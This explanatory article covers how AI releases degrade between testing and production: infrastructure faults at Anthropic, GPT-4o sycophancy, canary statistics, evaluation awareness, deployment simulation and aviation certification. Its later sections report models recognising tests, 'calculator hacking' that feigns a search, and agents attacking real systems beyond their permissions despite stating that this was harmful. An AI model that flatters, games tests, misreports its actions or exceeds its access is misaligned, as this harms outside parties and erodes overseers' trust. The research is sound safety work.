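The compiler fault affected the last step in generating each token, in which the server chooses one from the possible tokens. Suppose Claude is continuing "The capital of France is", and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "the" 0.03 and "located" 0.015. Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.005. To avoid nonsense, the server uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99. Here it keeps the first three, whose probabilities add up to 0.995, and picks one of them at random according to their probabilities.

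Sorting the tokens is slow because a large model's probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens and may make mistakes near the bottom of the list. Losing "located" would hardly matter, but losing "Paris" would force the model to write something else. Anthropic describes how this came to happen:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when they should always choose it. They added a workaround.
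2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to number precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable.
3. In late August, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch. Believing that they had removed the cause, the engineers also removed the workaround.
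4. The workaround had been hiding another fault. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results, and now nothing stopped them from reaching users.

A simplified example shows how the mismatch in the second step can remove a token. Between 0.5 and 1, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/256, so it stores 0.501 as 0.5. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.501, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high. The most probable token is then removed because its 16-bit value, 0.5, is below 0.501.

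The top-k fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools turned on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. As with the batch-dependent outputs described earlier, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, but here the error could be large.

Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed. While investigating, the engineers found that the exact operation was no longer too slow to use.

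### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the model by hand and deployed it to a small group first. The company says the benchmarks missed faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a stray character in a program and corrects it two steps later, the program still passes the benchmark, even though a user watching the screen has seen the error.

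Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the requests that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, which looked routine.

The company has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers, where the routing fault had occurred.

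Some engineers also wanted more basic tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who noticed that the published code for the compiler fault only printed its results. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code against known answers. Hearn has a point, because the ordinary processor gave correct answers to compare against. But a fault that depends on the surrounding operations can disappear when a test runs one operation alone, so Anthropic would have had to test the whole sampling step on TPUs at production batch sizes.

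### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code worsened again the next spring, this time because of the software around the model. That software builds each request, carries out the model's edits and commands, and controls how much of the earlier session the model receives. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces users' complaints to three changes in this software. The API was unaffected, so a robustness test that called the model directly could have given the same result throughout.

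On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. The high setting sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed. Most kept the default even after the company made the setting easier to see, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

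The caching fault began on 26 March. Servers store a processed copy of a conversation so that they don't have to read it all again at every turn. That copy is gone after an idle hour, so Anthropic decided to save work by removing old reasoning from the conversation once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept removing it at every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen its edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies.

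The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to spot. One, which ran only for staff, changed how messages queued. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April.

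Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer, reported in a blog post having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. This is one heavy user's guess, but it suggests that a test suite built around new sessions can miss much of real use.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. The drop could be due to chance, since it appeared on one evaluation out of many and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but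 the line was easy to withdraw.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed faults partly to staff not using the public build. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use that exact build. This should help, but it would not have been enough to catch the caching fault, which tests of the public build also missed, or the fault from the prompt change, which needed broader evaluations. Anthropic has promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, along with waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

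Users found much of the evidence themselves. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. The audit can't separate the effects of the three causes, but it shows that customers can monitor a product using records on their own machines.

OpenAI had dealt with similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of software on or off for some users. Sixty independent switches allow over a billion billion combinations, so no test environment can cover them all.

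The Codex team found no single large cause. A sampling bug had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. One version of the software also added two blank lines to each request, but the team concluded that they did not affect performance.

### GPT-4o and the missing test

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

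OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this may have happened. The company trains its models by rewarding some answers over others. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

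The update then did well in evaluations on fixed data. OpenAI also ran its usual safety evaluations, which concentrated on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the good evaluation and A/B test results despite the testers' unease.

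OpenAI had already written down that its models should not flatter. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, had an entire section on this. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no metric for it and no threshold that the update could fail. It therefore had no robustness objective in the sense used here.

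An objective could have specified, for example, that the model's score for a business plan may rise by at most half a point out of ten when the user claims to have written it. Without such an objective, matching the development environment to production would not have helped, because the same flattering model would have passed the same tests even in a perfect copy of production.

The A/B test was particularly unsuited to detecting this fault, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault could raise the scores that OpenAI was using to judge the update, and a larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

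OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned a testing phase in which volunteers could comment before a launch.

### What each stage of a release can detect

Staged release means exposing a new version to real use gradually, so that a fault reaches few people before somebody notices it. It usually begins with a fixed test set, like the bracket factory's stored photographs. Pairing makes such tests sensitive, but they reveal only faults that their inputs trigger and their scoring recognises. A fixed set could have exposed the caching fault if it had included sessions that resumed after an idle hour, or the flattery if someone had scored it. (A model may also recognise a familiar test and behave differently in it.)

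Shadow traffic, as in Uber's shadow testing, uses copies of live requests instead of the stored inputs. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, calls this teeing and warns that it works badly in systems that keep state. If both versions share a cache, for example, the copied requests fill it and make the new version look faster than it is.

Conversations also carry state, because a user's second message responds to the old model's first answer. Shadow traffic therefore can't show how a conversation with the new model would have gone. Shadow traffic would probably have missed the caching fault too, because the new version of Claude Code built its requests incorrectly, and the shadow servers would have received copies of correct requests from the old version. Shadow traffic is better suited to catching the compiler fault, if the shadow servers use the same chips and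 batch sizes as production.

A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version before everyone receives it, and the other users form a control group. In Google's example, a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which may look like ordinary variation, so engineers have to measure the canary separately.

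They also need a fair comparison. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the makers of the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends a baseline that runs the old version but starts at the same time as the canary and receives the same amount and type of traffic. This avoids comparing newly started servers with ones that have been running for weeks. Comparing today's service with yesterday's is even riskier, because usage varies from day to day.

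Canaries are best at finding obvious failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says that a small sample can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but is too small for subtle measures. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Even on that estimate, most incidents would still need other safeguards.

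Waiting periods give slow faults time to appear. Graphite, a maker of software development tools, cites Amazon's practice of waiting at least an hour after the first machine receives a new version and at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions. An hour would have been too short to reveal Claude Code's caching fault, because a session first had to sit idle for more than an hour and then continue for several turns. Google's rule for slow jobs, that a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work, applies well here if the unit is a whole session, including idle time. Flattery may take even longer to detect. OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

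Rolling back to the previous version limits the harm from faults that tests miss. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the GPT-4o release and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A company can roll back faster if it keeps the old version running alongside the new one, because it then only has to redirect traffic, but this requires twice as many machines.

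Engineers can roll back a change without diagnosing the fault. Anthropic withdrew the new sampling code from Sonnet 4 even though it never reproduced the compiler fault there. But engineers need some idea of which change to reverse, and that is harder to work out when several faults overlap. Google therefore strongly advises running only one canary at a time.

### How many requests a canary needs

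Suppose a new version mishandles 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first. If the requests are independent, the chance that a canary receives at least one affected request among n is

1 - (1 - 0.008)^n.

A sample needs 373 requests to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Graphite quotes an Amazon example of a rule that requires at least 100 requests, but a sample of 100 would include an affected one only 55% of the time.

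The figure of 373 is enough only if every affected request produces an unmistakable signal, such as an error message. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records such a fault on 27 November 2026. The company first reported elevated errors at 10:34 and posted a fix at 10:40. In the 2025 incident, the servers returned ordinary-looking answers that were sometimes worse, and finding the causes took weeks.

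With ordinary-looking answers, the team has to compare rates. Suppose that some check marks 5% of answers as bad even when everything works, because users complain about good answers too or because the model makes mistakes. Let p be the rate of bad answers in the baseline and q the rate in the canary. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

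n = 6.18 × (p(1 - p) + q(1 - q))/(q - p)²

requests. The table gives the results for several versions of the fault, with p at 5%.

| Fault | Bad answers in the canary | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests affected, all of them answered badly | 5.76% | 10,900 |
| 0.8% affected, 15% of them answered badly | 5.08% | 925,000 |
| 16% affected, 15% of them answered badly | 6.6% | 2,600 |
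| Only requests on the wrong servers counted, 15% answered badly | 15% | 110 |

The second row is probably closest to the early routing fault, since Claude often recovers from mistakes, though the 15% is invented for illustration. If the canary receives 5% of traffic, the whole service has to handle 18.5 million requests before the canary has received 925,000. As with any non-significant result, the absence of an alarm before then doesn't show that the versions are equivalent.

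Sticky routing makes a sample less likely to include an affected request because requests in the same conversation are not independent. If 370 requests come from 37 conversations of ten messages, and each conversation stays on one server, the chance of including an affected conversation is only about 26%. The team should count conversations instead of requests.

The last row shows that measuring each group of servers separately takes far fewer requests. On the wrong servers the rise is from 5% to 15%, and about 110 requests of each kind are enough to detect it. It is hard to know which groups to compare. The Codex team trained statistical models that used the hardware, software version, time of day and other details to predict how many users would return each hour. The models pointed to the same older machines that had done worse in the evaluations. The team also changed its feedback tool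 so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

### Testing after release

Continuous testing in production can find faults that begin long after a release, such as the jump on 29 August. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to do this from outside the provider. The tester sends the same very short prompt every hour, asks for a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. A large shift in these probabilities from one day to the next suggests that something has changed.

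*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints from ten providers. The researchers put the cost of their method at 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeated questions from the MMLU knowledge test and $146 for Model Equality Testing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, compared with 0.878 for MMLU and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.

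The method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, and it can detect that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse. With 24 requests a day, it would have encountered the early routing fault about once every five days, and a single odd reading is easily dismissed as noise. It would have missed the Claude Code faults because the API had not changed. Monitoring the product requires running full sessions in it, including idle ones.

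### How common these checks are

Companies seldom publish their release procedures, but researchers can count the tests in open-source projects. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test files of 11 popular projects, including a self-driving system and a voice assistant. All had tests of the data, the model and small pieces of code. Only three had regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Compatibility tests, which check that software works in different computing environments, made up about 0.9% of the tests.

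One good example is the NuPIC project, which runs a standard set of experiments after every change and fails the change if accuracy drops below set thresholds. It also runs a small paired replay, feeding the same random inputs to the Python and C++ versions of an algorithm and comparing the results.

The sample is small, and the projects are older than today's language-model products. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to act. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests, 49.7% had benchmarks, evaluations or similar tests of what the model does, and only 5.1% had tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to redirect the model, or for other attacks.

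Both studies cover only public code. A project could run careful canary releases that leave no trace in the code, and a test file doesn't prove that anyone runs it. The figures are therefore a better guide to what developers check before release than to how they release.

Dai and colleagues also found a risk that resembles the Claude Code case. In 123 of the 157 projects, an action that the program checks during interactive use might also be reachable through another route, such as an automatic mode or an API. The researchers did not confirm that these routes were unsafe, but a team that tests an approval step only in the interactive version has no evidence about how it works in the automatic one.

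## Language models that can tell a test from real use

A language model can behave differently in development and production even when the hardware, software and settings are the same, because it may respond to signs that somebody is testing it. These signs are mostly in the input, such as an exam-style question or an invented company. A paired replay can't reveal the problem because it gives the same test inputs to both environments. A model that recognises them as a test in development will probably do so in production too, so the results will agree even if both differ from what users experience.

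Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. How far it distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test and on what it then does. Let a be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real ones that it takes for tests. Let p be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and q its failure rate otherwise. If the conversations are alike in other respects,

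failure rate in use - failure rate in testing = (a - b) × (q - p).

Suppose a model classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real uses as tests. It fails 1% of the time when it classifies an interaction as a test and 4% of the time when it classifies one as real use. The model then fails 1.03% of the time in testing and 3.85% of the time in use. The gap disappears if the model can't distinguish tests from real use, or if its failure rate is the same under either classification.

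### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the evaluation awareness of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- Detection: a separate copy of the model reads a whole conversation and decides whether it is a test or real use.
- Stated awareness: a monitor, which is another copy of the model, checks whether the written reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.
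- Metagaming: a monitor checks whether the model reasons about how people are overseeing its work.

They applied each measure to real ChatGPT conversations as a baseline, and to several kinds of test. (The simulated conversations in the table come from a method described below.)

| Conversations | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
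| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The detector wrongly flagged about one real conversation in 19 as a test, often because the user was trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with a school assignment. The detection rates mean little without this false positive rate, because a detector that labeled everything a test would also score 100%. The detector identified tests mainly by obvious features of their format, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

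Detection measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The detector is also given the whole conversation, including parts the working model had not reached when it made its decisions. On AIME, the detector recognised nearly every test, but the working model's reasoning seldom mentioned oversight. However, written reasoning can understate awareness, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

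The 26.8% rate for the scheming tests is an average over 15 very different tests. One of them, on sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations and had a rate of 43.7%, so it accounts for almost all the stated awareness. The monitor found none in eight of the other 14 tests.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence that models act on this awareness is less direct. Williams and colleagues had a monitor model rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and they don't measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

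In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, replayed part of a cybersecurity test with several models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attacked outsiders less than earlier Claude models did. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation, and models that do so generally don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

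A generally cautious model might both mention tests more often and attack less, so this correlation can't establish the cause. To do that, an experimenter has to change the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with a recorded session in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was about to act against a system outside its exercise. The researchers added evidence, such as security certificates, that the system was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the out-of-bounds action about 45% of the time. Here p and q were about equal, although both were much too high.

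A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that believes it is in a simulation may become reckless because no real person seems to be at risk. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as fake. A test can therefore understate or overstate how often a model fails in real use.

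### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a and b equal is to build tests from real use. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
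3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the scoring instructions for each known kind and count how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, score real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The method resembles shadow traffic but uses stored conversations. Like shadow traffic, it can't show how users would reply to the new model. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

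GPT-5.2 showed about as much evaluation awareness in simulated conversations as in real ones. But in this comparison it was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model would continue another model's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies were not in its own style.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

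Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 20 or 5. A margin in percentage points would be useless because many of the misbehaviours occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5.

For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, the researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the usual tests. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they found no failures in any model and so predicted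 no change. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the usual tests in 9. Nobody can know before release which rates will change a lot, so 12 in 13 overstates the reliability of any single forecast.

The study's main preregistered test compared the simulation's GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate on average. The assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed.

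The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast. However, an automated search of simulated conversations would have found this behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

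To find out why forecasts failed, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come mostly from the testing environment. The test was designed to get around evaluation awareness, but its largest errors came mainly from this ordinary difference between development and production. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software generating the replies differed from the production version, and says it has since fixed this.

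### Simulating tools and scoring realism

An agent's behaviour also depends on the files, programs and websites it uses. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so OpenAI has a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. This second model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

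Williams and colleagues scored realism by showing GPT-5.4 pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. The model would choose the simulated one half the time if it could not tell them apart. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time for basic simulations and 49.5% of the time with all four aids. The team used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's programming tool.

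A score near 50% means this judge couldn't tell the difference, but a better judge might. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the results, while the model under test was the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's ability to spot the simulation matters more than the judge's, and it may be greater.

### Privacy and rare events

The ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the sample could miss conversations where mistakes matter most.

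Outside researchers usually can't see such data, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Using the public data, the team could still correctly predict which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI cautions that conversations people volunteer to share may not represent sensitive uses, and that use of AI has changed since these conversations took place.

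Rare failures are harder to catch. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Even with about 700,000 conversations, the GPT-5.4 study was designed to rule out only new misbehaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming its search would find any that appeared at least ten times. A service that writes 100 million replies a day could produce a misbehaviour just below that rate almost 3,000 times a day.

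Oversampling the riskiest conversations and correcting for it afterwards could help with known kinds of failure. It would help less if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because old conversations contain few requests for them.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic describes four such incidents involving Claude models, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

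The exercises had other faults. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. One fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. In another exercise, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and issued a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a second misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session.

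The problem also affected an OpenAI model. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports a similar misconfiguration in an exercise run by the security firm Irregular, in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website. OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation.

Anthropic at first gave much the same explanation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), it treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that mistake, and that the company should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to judge what Claude believed.

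The main evidence comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from the outside systems, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly judged only 1% that way in its reasoning, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognise real systems but seldom did so during the task.

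Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The share of real cases that a model takes for tests, b, can therefore be much higher than the 5% OpenAI measured in ordinary conversations.

### What stopped the models?

In a separate incident at UK AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with a cybersecurity test. In this case, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

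Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the session from just before the worst of these actions, with simulated tools and no internet. In long sessions, a summary periodically replaces the earlier record, and the researchers edited this summary to say or suggest that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds when they asked it directly. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked as often as before, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every run.

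Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result partly depends on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5, when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

In robustness testing, a questionnaire is not a reliable substitute for a test of behaviour, because a model can give the right answer about a situation and then do the wrong thing in it, even when both tests use the same facts.

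Instructions stopped the models more often than facts did. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Its rate of interference was still about two-thirds even with added proof that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

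The placement of an instruction also affects how well it works. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns. Placement may help explain an apparent conflict between the two investigations. Anthropic found that one unambiguous line saying a system was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. That line came in the latest output, whereas UK AISI put its facts in a summary of earlier work.

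A team testing an agent should therefore state the agent's permissions in the same words and place as in production, and run sessions long enough for the model to drift from those permissions. A short test might produce only the 90% figure and not the 40% figure.

Replays are imprecise, however. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models 0% to 13% of the time. UK AISI's replays made the problem look more widespread. The choice of models, the starting point and the simulated responses could all account for the difference.

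### Can realistic tests settle the matter?

Supporters of realistic testing can cite deployment simulation, whose conversations gave GPT-5.2 no more signs of a test than real ones did. Williams and colleagues consider many of the method's largest forecasting errors to be fixable engineering problems. Anyone with the production data can also check its predictions after release. If the predictions keep improving, there will be less reason to suspect that models behave differently in testing than in use.

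The opposing view is that some difference between tests and real use always remains, and that a capable enough model could find it. Dangerous actions are the clearest case, because a responsible test has to prevent their consequences. UK AISI's cybersecurity tests were unusually realistic because models had access to the real internet, but that access also put outsiders at risk. The institute no longer provides it as standard in these tests, which makes them safer but less like real use. Anthropic describes building alignment tests that represent behaviour in real use as an open research problem, and expects that future models may recognise tests and selectively behave better in them.

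Taken literally, the second view would rule out almost all testing, since a stored photograph of a bracket never fully represents the next bracket on the line either. It matters how much a test differs from real use and whether anybody can measure the difference. OpenAI can measure it for common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, and the errors are usually small enough for the forecasts to be useful. For rare and drastic actions, there are hardly any real cases to compare with, so the sceptics have the better argument. Staged release doesn't help much with such actions, because a small group of early users is unlikely to encounter them.

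Good and bad results also deserve different weight. If a model behaves well while its reasoning mentions a test, the result is weak evidence about real use. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model correctly says that it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic doubts that these rates carry over to real use, partly because the environment was simulated and the software running the test was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway. The incidents support this recommendation, because a model that can mistake the real internet for a simulation can't be relied on to limit its reckless behaviour to simulations.

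A team can also include evaluation awareness in a robustness objective by treating signs of a test as a perturbation. It would run each scenario with and without those signs and require the difference between the two failure rates to fall within an equivalence margin. The objective also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate. In the experiment with added evidence of a real system, Mythos 5's rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%, so it might have passed the comparison while failing almost half the time.

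## What standards and aviation rules require

Uber, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much evidence they needed before a release, but a company that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft has to convince a regulator. In the European Union, that regulator is the aviation safety agency, EASA. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets out what the agency expects. Levels 1 and 2 cover AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight.

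The concept paper isn't binding by itself. But until formal rules exist, EASA bases the conditions it sets for individual projects on the concept paper's objectives, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for aerospace companies that have to meet such conditions (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins).

### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

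An aircraft's computer usually can't run the software that trained the model. Engineers therefore freeze the trained model, remove the parts that only training needs, convert it to another format, optimise it, and build it into software or a chip. EASA calls the result the inference model. Its main objectives for this stage ask the company to:

1. Write down the requirements for the conversion, including how far the two models' outputs may differ.
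2. Identify every conversion and optimisation, along with the tools that perform it, and check its effect on the model.
3. List the properties that have to survive, and verify that the conversion has not harmed them.
4. Identify the differences between the hardware and software used for training and those used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries, and assess their effects.
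5. Repeat the tests of performance, of stability under ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, and of robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, this time on the inference model.
6. Test the model on the target computer, and then connected to its sensors and neighbouring systems.

The company can skip the fourth step if it verifies all the model's properties on the target computer. This exemption is sensible because testing on that computer, like a paired replay, catches differences that nobody listed.

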